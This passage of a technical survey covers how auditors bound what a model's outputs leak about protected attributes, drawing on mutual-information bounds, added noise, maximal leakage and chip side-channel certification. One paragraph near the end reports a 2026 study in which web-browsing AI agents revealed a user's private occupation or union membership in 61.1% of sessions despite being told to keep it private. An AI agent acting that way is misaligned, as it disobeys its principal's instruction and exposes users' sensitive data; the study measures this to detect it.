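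The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly on the task for which Jovanović and colleagues built the cells, where FARE's best accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points below that of a classifier with the original data. The loss was larger when they reused the outputs to predict five other health conditions. With the measured gap held to 0.20 or less, FARE was 0.5 to 5.6 points less accurate than the best method without a certificate. The certified limits in these transfer tasks ranged from 0.48 to 0.73. Holding the measured gap to 0.05 lowered them to between 0.12 and 0.57.

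The same procedure can certify separation if the auditor runs it only among people with the same true outcome. Each certificate applies to the population the auditor sampled, so a lender that enters a new market needs a new certificate.

### Limits in bits

Stefani and colleagues give confidence intervals for mutual information itself when both variables have finitely many values. Their method starts from the table of observed frequencies, with one entry for each combination of attribute and output. If the table has M entries and n people, then with probability at least 1 − α the absolute differences between observed and true frequencies add up to no more than

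√( (2/n) ln((2^M − 2)/α) )

The last step is to calculate how much the mutual information could change if the frequencies moved by that amount. The first version uses the largest change possible for any table of that size. The second starts from the observed table and finds the highest values of H(A) and H(Y) and the lowest joint entropy within the allowed distance.

In one of their examples, with 100,000 samples and a true value of 0.105 bits, the first version gave an upper limit of 0.256 bits and the second gave 0.157 bits. Repeated simulation suggested that an ideal interval would have ended at about 0.108 bits. For the lender's scores, which leak 0.0145 bits, the same formulas with 10,000 people give upper limits of 0.48 and 0.06 bits.

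FARE's cell-by-cell approach gives a tighter limit on the same example. For a binary attribute, H(A) is at most 1 bit, so the leakage is at most 1 bit minus the average uncertainty within the cells. The auditor replaces each cell's uncertainty with the lowest value that its Clopper-Pearson interval allows, then averages over a second sample and adds Hoeffding's margin. With 10,000 people in each sample, the upper limit is about 0.024 bits. By Fano's inequality, that still allows a parity gap of 0.18. An auditor who mainly cares about parity gaps should therefore certify them directly.

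### How the limit grows with the number of outputs

Even when a model's outputs don't depend on group, the output frequencies observed in two finite samples rarely match exactly, and the difference tends to grow with the number of possible outputs. With n people per group and k equally likely outputs, the total variation distance between these frequencies averages about √(k/(πn)), as long as each output appears many times. For 5,000 people per group, this is about 0.06 with 50 outputs and 0.18 with 500.

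On average, this error never makes the apparent distance too low, because chance differences between two samples tend to make the groups look further apart. Changing one person's output moves the apparent distance by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then implies, with 95% confidence, that the true distance is at most the apparent distance plus √(ln 20/n), which is 0.024 for 5,000 people per group.

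The next table compares this limit with the one FARE's steps give when nothing leaks. The FARE column assumes that the auditor knows the groups are equally large and has data on another 10,000 people for the averaging step.

| Equally likely outputs | Apparent total variation distance | Limit from adding 0.024 | Limit from FARE's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
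| 500 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

FARE's limit is looser because it allows for the worst error in every cell at once. Even the tighter limit becomes uninformative when outputs rarely repeat. If every person gets a different output, the two groups have no outputs in common, and the apparent distance is 1 for every model.

Measuring the leakage of each output separately and adding up the results avoids dealing with every combination of outputs, of which twenty yes-or-no outputs already have more than a million, but the sum can be lower than what the outputs leak together. *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*, by Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, presents this sum as an upper bound for a layer of artificial neurons that each output 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities set by the input. The lemma behind the bound is false in general.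 In the lender's XOR example, the mortgage decision and the card decision each leak 0 bits about the applicant's group, so the sum is 0, but together they leak 1 bit.

An auditor can bound a layer's total leakage by adding up what each neuron reveals about the model's whole input, because the neurons' random choices are independent once the input is fixed. A neuron that outputs 1 with a probability between 45% and 55% can reveal at most 0.0072 bits about the input, so a layer of 64 such neurons leaks at most 0.46 bits about any attribute. This limit comes from the neurons' known randomness, and it holds even though the layer has 2^64 possible outputs.

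### Adding noise of a known size

The same idea works for vectors of ordinary numbers. Suppose the model computes a vector M with d coordinates, and the owner releases Y = M + B, where B is Gaussian noise with variance s² in each coordinate, independent of everything else. If the mean squared length of M is at most C², then

I(A;Y) ≤ (d/2) log₂(1 + C²/(d s²))

The derivation takes four steps:

1. The attribute can affect Y only through M, so by the data processing inequality, I(A;Y) is at most I(M;Y).
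2. Once M is known, only the noise is uncertain, so I(M;Y) is the entropy of Y minus the entropy of the noise.
3. Among all distributions with the same variances and correlations, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Treating Y as Gaussian can therefore only raise the result, which becomes ½ Σ log₂(1 + λᵢ/s²), where the λᵢ are the variances of M along its d main directions.
4. These variances add up to at most C². The sum of logarithms is largest when they are all equal, which gives the formula.

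Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, prove a more general form of the bound in step 3 that allows different amounts of noise in different directions. They point out that without added noise there is in general no useful upper bound, because the model's output could have any distribution. Neural estimators don't give them one either, because the estimates come without a high-confidence limit.

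For a vector with 64 coordinates, C = 1 and s = 5, the limit is 32 × log₂(1 + 1/1600), or about 0.029 bits. With two groups of equal size, no attacker can guess a person's group correctly more than 60% of the time, and no decision rule can have a parity gap above about 0.20. The owner can guarantee C = 1 by shortening any longer vector to length 1. The certificate then needs no sample of people, so it has no sampling error and covers groups that nobody tested.

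Extra coordinates barely weaken this guarantee. As d grows with C and s fixed, the upper bound approaches C²/(2s² ln 2), which is still 0.029 bits.

Xiao and Devadas also convert a limit on information into a limit on attacker accuracy for groups of unequal size. If 70% of people belong to the majority group, an attacker can be right 70% of the time by always guessing that group. If the mutual information is at most 0.029 bits, their theorem caps the attacker's accuracy at about 79%.

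The limit makes the output much less useful because it applies to everything the output reveals about the input. A lender who tries to predict a balanced outcome, such as which half of borrowers will repay early, also cannot be right more than 60% of the time. In the example, each coordinate's noise has a standard deviation of 5, while the whole vector has a length of at most 1. Flipping a yes-or-no decision at random 40% of the time gives the same guarantees of at most 0.029 bits and a parity gap of at most 0.20. FARE's cells are more useful because the tree can mix protected groups while still separating people by outcome.

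The noise also has to stay the same if someone requests an output again. An attacker who collects 25 copies of the same vector with fresh noise can average them, which reduces the noise's standard deviation from 5 to 1 and raises the limit on the leakage to 0.72 bits.

Some models need less noise than C alone suggests. If the vectors vary mostly in a few directions, Xiao and Devadas add more noise in those directions and less elsewhere. To find the directions, they run the model on many random inputs and estimate the variances from its outputs. The theorem that sets the number of runs contains an unspecified constant κ, so the auditor needs a value for κ before the procedure yields a numerical certificate. *Residual-PAC Privacy*, a later paper that takes a different approach to the same problem, also builds on this procedure.

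The bound is loose when the noise is small and the model's output is far from Gaussian. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) calls it a Gaussian surrogate bound because it replaces the real output with a Gaussian one. For example, if a model outputs either −1 or +1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 3.3 bits, even though an output with two possible values can carry at most 1 bit.

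For models with internal randomness, Xiao and Devadas give a second procedure. The auditor runs the model on m random pairs of inputs and measures the average squared distance ψ between the two outputs, after matching the random runs. To limit the leakage to v nats, the owner adds noise with variance (ψ + c)/(2v), where c is a safety margin. If no output is longer than r, the limit holds with confidence 1 − γ once m is at least 8r⁴ ln(1/γ)/c². With r = 1 and c = 0.1, about 2,400 pairs give 95% confidence. If ψ is 0.5, a limit of 0.02 nats (0.029 bits) requires noise with a standard deviation of 3.9 instead of 5. Unlike the limit from shortening vectors, this one assumes that the simulated inputs resemble the real ones.

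### When the probability of every output is known

Gaussian noise is one case in which the auditor knows p(y|x), the probability or density of each output y for a given input x. Poole and colleagues describe a general upper bound for such cases:

I(X;Y) ≤ E[log p(Y|X)/q(Y)]

Here q is any distribution over outputs that the auditor chooses. The bound exceeds the true value by the KL divergence of the real output distribution from q, so it is exact when q matches the real distribution. For the noisy vector, setting q to the noise distribution centred on zero gives a bound of C²/(2s²) nats, again 0.029 bits. Since the attribute affects the output only through the input, any upper bound on I(X;Y) also bounds I(A;Y).

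This method can be applied to a language model because multiplying the model's token probabilities gives the exact probability of a whole letter. But the bound can be loose, because I(X;Y) counts everything the letter reveals about the prompt, including harmless details. If each letter repeats a loan amount that is one of 1,000 equally common values, that detail alone raises the bound to about 10 bits or more, even though a binary attribute can leak at most 1 bit.

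Choosing q more cleverly does not help. Poole and colleagues suggest a leave-one-out bound, which sets q to the average of p(y|x) over the other inputs in a batch. Suppose a letter has probability 2^−100 given its own prompt, but only 2^−160 on average given other applicants' prompts, because it mentions its own applicant's name and amount. That letter contributes 60 bits to the bound. Poole and colleagues also find that the bound has high bias and variance when the batch is too small.

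The auditor could try to subtract the harmless information, as Gupta, Ferber and colleagues do by comparing people within the same group. However, an InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With 10,000 prompts from each group, the auditor could subtract at most 13.3 of the 60 bits. The upper bound would still be more than 46 bits for an attribute with 1 bit of entropy.

Token probabilities are much more useful if the auditor writes the prompts. Suppose the auditor flips a fair coin to decide whether each test application describes a man or a woman. The model writes a letter, and the auditor computes the letter's probability under both versions of the application. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability p that the application described a woman, and the letter contributes 1 − h(p) bits to the mutual information estimate, where h is the binary entropy.

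The average contribution is the leakage to someone who sees the letter and the rest of the application. It is at least as large as the leakage from the letter alone, because the coin flip is independent of the rest of the application. Every contribution lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% upper limit with 150,000 independently sampled letters is about 0.003 bits above the average. The auditor has to use the probabilities from which the model samples, after any change to its temperature or list of allowed tokens. The certificate covers only the stated sex in the test applications. Real applications may also reveal sex through details such as a name or a job history, and the model may respond to those.

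### Why CLUB loses its guarantee

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, propose an upper bound that does not need q. In an audit, it would be

E_true[log p(Y|A)] − E_shuffled[log p(Y|A)]

By Jensen's inequality, this difference is at least I(A;Y), with equality only when A and Y are independent. For the lender's scores, the difference is 0.029 bits, twice the true leakage, and a factor of about two is typical for small leaks. The bound becomes infinite if one group sometimes receives an output that the other never does.

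An auditor seldom knows p(y|a), the distribution of outputs within each group, even for a model whose p(y|x) is known. It depends on which inputs are common in that group. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a network to approximate the unknown distribution, and state that the result no longer guarantees an upper bound. Its value is

I(A;Y) + D_shuffled − D_true

where D_true is the KL divergence of the true pairs' distribution from the one that the network implies, and D_shuffled is the same divergence for shuffled pairs. The learned CLUB is still an upper bound if D_true is no larger than D_shuffled, meaning that the network describes the true pairs at least as well as it describes shuffled ones.

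The lender's XOR example violates this condition. Suppose the network treats the mortgage and card decisions as independent within each group. Half of each group gets each product, so the network gives every combination of decisions a probability of one quarter, whatever the group. These probabilities match the shuffled pairs exactly, so D_shuffled is 0, but D_true is 1 bit. The learned CLUB is therefore 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 bits, although the two decisions together reveal everyone's group. More generally, the estimate is exactly zero for any network that ignores the attribute.

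Cheng and colleagues show that when the condition fails, the error is no larger than D_true, so a good enough network gives a good estimate. But to certify leakage below 0.01 bits, the auditor would have to know that D_true is smaller than that. Measuring D_true requires the true distribution, which the network was meant to replace.

In tests on 20-dimensional Gaussian data, the learned version of CLUB mostly stayed above the true value, as an upper bound should. The true values were 2 to 10 nats, far more than a binary attribute can carry, and the network modelled outputs as Gaussian, which suited the simpler of the two tests. CLUB also works well as a training objective. When Cheng and colleagues used it to limit how much a digit classifier's internal vector retained about the image, the learned version gave an error rate of 1.06%, slightly better than the 1.10% with the true distribution.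 They suggest that the approximation adds helpful randomness to training, but that kind of error would make a certificate unreliable.

### Maximal leakage

The limits so far are on mutual information or the parity gap. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define another measure, maximal leakage, by how much an output helps someone guess a secret. For any secret that affects the output only through A, take the best chance of guessing it with the output and divide by the best chance without it. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest such ratio over all possible secrets. Issa and colleagues prove that it has a simple formula:

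L(A→Y) = log₂ Σ_y max_a p(y|a)

For a binary attribute, the sum of the larger probabilities is 1 + TV, so maximal leakage is log₂(1 + TV). The lender's scores have a total variation distance of 0.1 and a maximal leakage of 0.138 bits. With groups of equal size, seeing the scores raises the attacker's accuracy from 50% to 55%, a factor of 1.1.

Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, and it can be larger by any factor. The next table compares the two measures on examples from the first section.

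| What the output reveals | Total variation distance | Mutual information (bits) | Maximal leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's three scores, equal groups | 0.10 | 0.0145 | 0.138 |
| Approval rates of 50% and 30%, equal groups | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.263 |
| The same rates, second group 1% of people | 0.20 | 0.0012 | 0.263 |
| Certain disclosure for 1% of people, equal groups | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

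The third row shows the main advantage of maximal leakage for a fairness audit. It depends on which groups exist but not on their size, so discrimination against a small minority counts as much as it would against a larger group. The last row shows that maximal leakage, like mutual information, gives little weight to an output that reveals the attribute with certainty but rarely occurs. Issa and colleagues accept this deliberately because they assume that a system's designer can tolerate a disclosure with a low enough probability.

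The two measures can also rank models differently. Issa and colleagues discuss an example of two systems that leak information about a random 128-bit secret. The first reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time and otherwise almost nothing, while the second always reveals the first 17 bits. Mutual information is slightly lower for the first system, at 16.2 bits against 17. But an attacker can guess the whole secret at least one time in eight from the first system, and practically never from the second. Maximal leakage better reflects this danger, at 125 bits for the first system and 17 for the second.

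When an auditor knows p(y|x), maximal leakage from the model's whole input is also easier to compute than mutual information. Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020), in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric*, explain that it requires only p(y|x) and a list of the inputs that can occur, whereas mutual information also requires the inputs' probabilities. For a deterministic model, maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A yes-or-no decision therefore at most doubles anyone's chance of guessing any secret about the applicant. This guarantee is useful for a secret with 1,000 equally likely values, since the chance rises from 0.1% to at most 0.2%. For a balanced binary attribute, doubling 50% gives 100%, so the number of outputs alone guarantees nothing.

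An auditor who doesn't know p(y|x) has to estimate maximal leakage from samples, and the sample size needed again depends on the number of possible outputs. Issa and colleagues prove that it grows almost in proportion to the number of outputs divided by θ, the smallest probability of any value of the attribute. If the smallest group makes up 1% of people, θ is 0.01, and the auditor needs roughly 50 times as many people as when there are two equally large groups. Without a lower limit on θ, no sample size is enough.

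## How chip security evaluators certify leakage

Since the late 1990s, cryptographers have studied how a chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions reveal its secret key. An evaluator estimating this leakage has nearly the same problem as an auditor. The measurement is a long vector of numbers, like a model's output, and the secret has few values because evaluators usually examine the key one byte at a time. Masure's *Side-channel Analysis of Cryptographic Implementations* describes the French certification scheme, in which a developer designs the chip, a laboratory evaluates its security claims and the national agency ANSSI issues the certificate.

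In leakage certification, chip evaluators aim to show that their statistical model extracts nearly all the information in the measurements, not that the chip leaks nothing. *Towards Easy Leakage Certification*, by Durvaux, Standaert and Merino Del Pozo, distinguishes this from leakage detection, which tests whether a chip leaks at all.

### Why evaluators measure leakage in bits

An attacker can combine many measurements of a chip that keeps using the same key. If one measurement carries I bits about a key byte, N independent measurements carry at most N × I bits. By Fano's inequality, recovering the byte with 90% probability takes about 6.7 bits, so the attacker needs at least 6.7/I measurements. That is about 670 measurements at 0.01 bits each and 6,700 at 0.001 bits. *Best Information is Most Successful*, by de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues, establishes a link of this kind between mutual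 information and the number of measurements for any method of attack.

An evaluator therefore learns more from mutual information than from a failed attack. *Evaluating and Designing Against Side-Channel Leakage* (Standaert, 2021) warns of a "false sense of security" when an attack fails only because the attacker's model is inaccurate.

### Perceived information

Write K for the key byte, L for the measurement and m(k|l) for the probability that the evaluator's model gives to key value k after measurement l. The perceived information is

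PI = H(K) + Σₖ p(k) Σₗ p(l|k) log₂ m(k|l)

The evaluator estimates perceived information by fitting the model to some measurements and averaging log₂ m(k|l) over new ones. Perceived information has the same form as the classifier bound, so it is a lower bound on the mutual information and is negative if the model is bad enough.

Durvaux, Standaert and Veyrat-Charvillon (2014), in *How to Certify the Leakage of a Chip?*, divide the shortfall into two parts. Estimation error comes from having too few measurements to fit the model well. Assumption error, like the expressiveness gap, remains however many measurements the evaluator takes.

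The researchers tested a small processor running AES, a standard encryption algorithm. For each of the 256 values of a target byte, they took 1,000 measurements and randomised the rest of the input and key. They then divided the 256,000 measurements into ten parts, fitted each model to nine and computed perceived information on the tenth, repeating this for each part. The spread of the ten results shows the estimation error. A regression model with 17 terms needed fewer measurements to stabilise than a model with a separate Gaussian distribution for each byte value. However, it stabilised at a lower level of perceived information, evidently because its assumptions prevented it from capturing some of the leakage.

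A small spread does not show that the better model is good enough, because its assumptions may be wrong too. Durvaux and colleagues therefore simulate measurements from the fitted model and compare the distances between pairs of simulated measurements with the distances between simulated and real ones. If the model is correct, both sets of distances have the same distribution. The evaluator accepts the model when estimation error alone could explain any difference between them.

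This test is easier to pass with fewer measurements because a larger estimation error can hide a larger assumption error. Standaert adds that the result is only qualitative, so an evaluator who detects a wrong assumption does not learn how many bits the model misses.

### Hypothetical information as an upper bound

Bronchain, Hendrickx and colleagues (2019), in *Leakage Certification Revisited*, provided the first quantitative tools by pairing perceived information with an upper bound. Hypothetical information is what a chip would leak if it behaved exactly as the model predicts:

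HI = H(K) + Σₖ p(k) Σₗ m(l|k) log₂ m(k|l)

The formula is the same as the one for perceived information, except that it uses the model's distribution of measurements, m(l|k), instead of the real one. The evaluator can calculate it without further measurements.

When the model is the table of observed frequencies, hypothetical information is, on average, an upper bound on the mutual information. Like other estimates based on observed frequencies, it falls towards the true value as the sample grows. The guarantee requires a finite set of possible measurements and a known distribution for the secret. Chip evaluators meet the second condition by choosing keys uniformly, and an auditor could meet it by recruiting equal numbers from each group.

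Estimating the secret's entropy from the same sample can break the guarantee. If an output reveals the attribute completely, the true leakage equals the attribute's entropy, but computing that entropy from observed frequencies underestimates it on average.

Masure, Cassiers and colleagues prove in *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators* (2023) that the average excess is at most BQ/N, where Q is the number of values of the secret and B is the number of possible measurements. If a measurement consists of D numbers with ω bits each, B is 2^(ωD), so the excess can grow exponentially with D. For a binary attribute and an output of ten 4-bit numbers, bringing this bound down to 0.01 nats requires N to be about 2 × 10^14 people.

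The effect is severe even at ordinary sample sizes. With 10,000 people in two equal groups and a model that leaks nothing, empirical hypothetical information averages 0.004 bits for 50 equally likely outputs, 0.42 bits for 5,000 and almost 1 bit for a million. If no output repeats, the estimate equals the attribute's entropy, so it is the same in the coin world and the codebook world.

For a single sample, Masure and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, empirical hypothetical information lies within

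log₂(N) √(8 ln(4/δ)/N)

bits of its average. Adding this margin gives an upper confidence limit on the leakage. For a million people and 95% confidence the margin is 0.12 bits, which would allow a parity gap of 0.40 even if the empirical value were zero. With 10,000 people the margin is 0.79 bits, so FARE's cell-by-cell method is far better for an output such as the lender's three scores.

### When the two bounds agree on the wrong answer

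The empirical version needs so much data that evaluators wanted to use hypothetical information with simple models such as Gaussians. Bronchain and colleagues conjectured that hypothetical information would at least stay above the perceived information of the same model. Masure and colleagues disproved this with a simulated chip that used masking, a common protection. A masked chip splits a secret into random shares whose XOR is the secret, so one share alone reveals nothing. The lender's mortgage and card decisions hide group membership in the same way.

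Masure and colleagues fitted Gaussian models at three noise levels. At the highest, the real distribution was close to Gaussian, and hypothetical information and perceived information both converged to the mutual information. At the two lower levels, both stayed below the mutual information. Across the experiments, hypothetical information settled above perceived information in some cases and below it in others.

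A model can be wrong even when its perceived and hypothetical information are exactly equal. The model that caused CLUB's error treats the lender's two decisions as independent within each group. Under that model both quantities are zero, although the true leakage is 1 bit. *Towards Easy Leakage Certification* had already reported that comparing the two does not reliably reveal wrong assumptions, because overestimating the noise can compensate for an error in the average measurement.

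### Training information

Masure and colleagues replace hypothetical information with training information, which is the model's score on the measurements used to fit it. Overfitting inflates this score, so an audit would normally discard it, but the inflation makes it useful as an upper bound. The model that fits a sample best scores at least as well on that sample as any other model in its family, including the one that would do best on unlimited data. Averaged over samples, training information is therefore at least as high as the most information the family could extract, which Masure and colleagues call the learnable information. This maximum equals the usable information of Xu and colleagues when the family can also predict the true group shares.

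| Quantity | What the evaluator computes | What it bounds on average | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived information | The model's score on new measurements | Mutual information, from below | Known distribution of the secret |
| Empirical hypothetical information | The score of observed frequencies against themselves | Mutual information, from above | Finite set of measurements, known distribution of the secret |
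| Hypothetical information with a simpler model | The model's score against its own predictions | Nothing in general | The bound requires the model's assumptions to match the real distribution |
| Training information | The model's score on its training measurements | Learnable information, from above | Training finds the best fit in the family |

Training information's main advantage is that it converges much faster than the empirical version of hypothetical information. If the family contains the true distribution, the gap between training and perceived information shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. Ignoring logarithms and limits on the size of inputs and weights, the gap is also proportional to QD for a linear logistic regression and at most to QWL for a network with W weights and L layers. Neither expression is exponential in D. If the family may not contain the true distribution,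 the guaranteed rate for both models is about 1/√N.

An evaluator can therefore measure the gap on a small sample and predict how many measurements will close it. Masure and colleagues illustrate this with 500,000 public measurements of an unprotected AES chip, using 100 time points from each. 100,000 measurements were enough to conclude that linear models could extract less than 0.1 bits per measurement, and an evaluator could have predicted that number from about 10,000. In a simulation of a masked chip, a neural network could learn more than the simpler models but needed at least a hundred times as many measurements.

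If perceived information exceeds a target set in advance, the chip fails. If training information is below the target, Masure and colleagues call the result guaranteed security. That guarantee covers only attackers who use the chosen family of models. Masure and colleagues also acknowledge in a talk on the work that training information loses its connection to mutual information.

### A return to direct estimation

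In *Leakage Certification Made Simple*, Chowdhury, Roy and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluators should estimate mutual information directly and compare it with the amount their model extracts. They use a nearest-neighbour estimator designed for mixtures of discrete and continuous data. It was more accurate than earlier estimators on simulated chips with two or three measured quantities. On 30 selected time points from a real chip, it indicated that two neural networks extracted far less than all the available information.

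This can alert an evaluator to a weak model, which perceived information alone cannot do. But the estimator is only consistent (it approaches the true value as the sample grows), so it does not provide an upper confidence limit. Choosing 30 informative time points avoids much of the irrelevant variation that makes nearest-neighbour methods fail on long vectors.

### Classifiers against other estimators

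Gupta and colleagues compared classifier-based estimates of mutual information with three alternatives: MINE; a model that fits Gaussians to each class; and PC-softmax, a neural classifier that corrects for unequal class sizes. Their own estimates came from two automated learning tools: AutoGluon, which searches over many kinds of classifier, and TabPFN, a network pre-trained on many datasets.

They first simulated Gaussian data with 2 to 20 dimensions and 2 to 10 classes. To control the leakage, they either replaced some of the labels at random or moved the classes closer together. They averaged each method's error over ten datasets per setting and expressed it as a fraction of the secret's entropy. With balanced classes and no added noise, TabPFN with one form of recalibration had an error of 0.003. When they randomised half of the labels, the error rose to 0.212, but two other forms of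 recalibration reduced it to about 0.067. For a balanced binary attribute, an error of that size is 0.067 bits, which is enough for a parity gap of 0.30. MINE generalised worst across the settings.

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the estimates could detect real timing leaks in OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic. Vulnerable servers took longer to process some incorrectly formatted messages. Each test collection contained five leaking and five non-leaking systems, with roughly 900 to 4,100 records per system and at least 124 features. The mutual information methods reported a leak if at least five of the ten best models gave estimates significantly above zero, after a correction for multiple tests.

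| Data | Extra processing time | Classifier-based method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in the smaller class | Up to 25 microseconds | Recalibrated TabPFN | 69% |
| 30% in the smaller class | Up to 25 microseconds | Recalibrated TabPFN | 58% |
| Balanced | Up to 25 microseconds | AutoGluon | About 68% |
| Unbalanced | Over 25 microseconds | Recalibrated TabPFN | About 94% |
| Balanced | Over 25 microseconds | Recalibrated TabPFN | About 99% |

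The three alternative estimators were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The classifiers also had trouble with small leaks. Tests based on TabPFN's accuracy or its pattern of errors missed every leak when the delay fell below 16 microseconds on balanced data or 35 microseconds on unbalanced data. On unbalanced data, AutoGluon tended to report leaks that did not exist, especially with delays under 20 microseconds.

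These results favour classifiers for detecting leaks. They do not give an upper or lower bound on leakage, because the formula that Gupta and colleagues use scores a classifier against its own predictions, much as hypothetical information does.

### What carries over to audits of AI models

An auditor can adopt the paired scores immediately, because any classifier trained with log loss has a training score and a held-out score. The next table shows approximate average scores for plain logistic regression on the earlier Gaussian example, in which an output with 1,000 coordinates leaks 0.0144 bits. Logistic regression is the right model family for these data.

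| People used for training | Perceived information (bits) | Training information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.058 | 0.087 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0.029 |
| 200,000 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

With 50,000 people, the held-out estimate alone suggests that nothing leaks. The training score shows that the classifier might still extract 0.029 bits with more data, and the auditor can use the gap between the two scores to estimate how much more to collect. In the lender's XOR example, the two scores are misleading. With 10,000 people, logistic regression averages about −0.00014 bits on held-out data and 0.00014 bits on training data, although the two decisions together leak 1 bit.

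The training score also loses its guarantee if training does not find the best fit. Both scores still need confidence limits. Masure and colleagues show that the random variation shrinks only as 1/√N, even when the average gap shrinks as 1/N.

Chip evaluators also have much more control over their data. They choose the key, repeat the same operation and can usually take more measurements if the gap is too wide. Standaert's diagram of standard practice extends to about 2^30 (a billion) measurements. An auditor cannot assign a sex or an age to a real person, and running the model again on the same people adds no one to the sample. Auditors can assign these attributes in test applications, but this restores only part of the control.

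Knowledge of the hardware also helps evaluators choose a family of models. Masure and colleagues could identify the last round of encryption in the raw measurements and keep only the time points around it. An auditor of text or embeddings usually has no comparable knowledge of where a protected attribute might appear.

The two settings also require different precision. A leakage of 0.1 bits per measurement may be an acceptable target for part of a chip's evaluation, but 0.1 bits of leakage about a balanced protected attribute would allow a parity gap of 0.37. If the estimation error shrinks as 1/N, tightening the target from 0.1 to 0.001 bits takes about a hundred times as much data.

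For very secure chips, even a billion measurements may be too few, so evaluators combine estimates with proofs about the design. Standaert explains that if a masked chip splits a secret into d shares, the information leaked about the whole secret is below roughly the d-th power of the information leaked about one share. A laboratory that measured 0.1 bits per share could infer a limit of around 0.001 bits for three shares without estimating such a small number directly. The proof requires enough noise and shares that leak independently, but physical effects in the circuit can break that independence. An auditor can use a comparable argument only if the model's owner builds in randomness with known properties, such as noise added to every output.

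## What an audit can report from an estimate near zero

Unless a model's owner has limited the model's outputs to a few values or added noise of a known size, an auditor has only an estimate from a sample. A lower confidence limit above zero, computed on held-out data, is evidence at the stated confidence that the model leaks, whatever form the leak takes. An estimate near zero shows only that the auditor's methods found no leakage in this sample. That result is informative only if the auditor also shows how large a leak the same methods would have found.

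### Shuffling the attributes

Randomly reassigning attributes among the people in a sample breaks any link between attribute and output. Estimates on shuffled data therefore show what a method returns when nothing leaks. With a trained attacker, the test takes four steps:

1. Train the attacker on some of the people, freeze it, and compute the leakage estimate on the rest.
2. Shuffle the attributes of the held-out people, leave their outputs alone, and compute the estimate again.
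3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffled estimates that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

A p-value of 0.05 or less is the usual standard for evidence of a leak. *Stopping-Time Leakage in Blind Quantum Delegation* (2026) measures how much a stopping time reveals about a secret. It uses 200 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. To correct for bias, it also subtracts the average estimate on shuffled data from the estimate on the real data. This correction is heuristic because the bias may differ when the variables depend on each other, so the paper also reports a held-out lower bound.

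Shuffling can expose a leak even when the estimate is negative. The overconfident attacker had an estimate of −0.0018 bits on the lender's three scores, although it guessed the group as accurately as the scores allowed. On shuffled data its average estimate would be −0.063 bits, because its confident guesses would be right only half the time. With 10,000 held-out people, the real estimate would be higher than practically every shuffled one. The auditor could conclude that the model leaks but could not put a useful lower limit on how much.

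Estimates from shuffled data do not give an upper limit on leakage, despite the name "zero leakage upper bound". *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) uses that name for the 95% limit it gets from 1,000 simulations without any leak, computed with a tool called leakiEst. Cherubin and colleagues explain that leakiEst declares evidence of leakage when the estimate on the real data is far from the estimates without leakage. An estimate below the 95% limit is only a non-significant test result.

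### Planting leaks of known size

An auditor can plant leaks in the data to measure what the test would miss. One way is to keep the outputs and replace the real attributes with invented ones. Suppose half of a lender's letters mention the applicant's employer. The auditor assigns each applicant to an invented group 1 with probability 56% if the letter mentions an employer and 44% if it does not. The letters then leak 1 − h(0.56), or about 0.010 bits, about the invented group. To plant a pattern that the letters do not contain, such as a different greeting for each group, the auditor has to assign groups at random and then edit the text.

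The planted leaks should vary in form as well as size, for example:

- one word or phrase that is slightly more common in one group
- a small shift spread over hundreds of coordinates of a vector
- a combination of two features, neither of which reveals anything alone
- certain disclosure for 1% of people and none for the rest
- a difference in length, punctuation or layout

The auditor then runs the whole procedure, including training the attacker, on each altered dataset, with as many people as in the real audit. Repeating this on 100 datasets for each form and size of leak gives a detection rate. If the procedure finds a leak in 95 of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that it finds leaks of that kind at least about 90% of the time. The report should list the smallest leak of each form that the procedure found this reliably.

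An audit that uses only logistic regression would miss a planted XOR leak of a full bit. From that miss, the auditor would learn to add a more flexible attacker before drawing any conclusion from an estimate of zero. Someone other than the person who builds the attackers should choose the leaks, so that the attackers are not tailored to them.

However, planted leaks represent only the forms of leak that someone thought of. For example, the auditor could plant a leak of 1 bit by setting each invented attribute to the last bit of a secret hash of the letter, and no feasible attacker without the secret would find it. Gupta and colleagues describe a related weakness in earlier work on computer security, where detectors trained on systems with deliberately introduced leaks do not transfer easily to unknown leaks.

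A different test is to plant a fact in the model's input and see whether the model passes it on. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that browse the web for a user. An agent first read a private fact on one website, such as the user's occupation or trade union. It then did a task on a second website that offered one option for each possible fact and a general option for everyone. Agents that had read such a fact revealed it by their choice in 61.1% of sessions, despite an instruction to keep it private.

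A matching choice alone would not prove a leak, since an agent might choose that option whatever it had read. Shahriar and colleagues therefore varied the fact from session to session and ran control sessions without it. An auditor of letters could likewise vary or omit the sex stated in test applications.

### How many people a near-chance result requires

An attacker whose accuracy is close to 50% may be guessing, or the sample may be too small to show that it does slightly better. For two groups of equal size, the number of held-out people needed to detect an attacker with true accuracy p is

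n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.645 sets a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detection.

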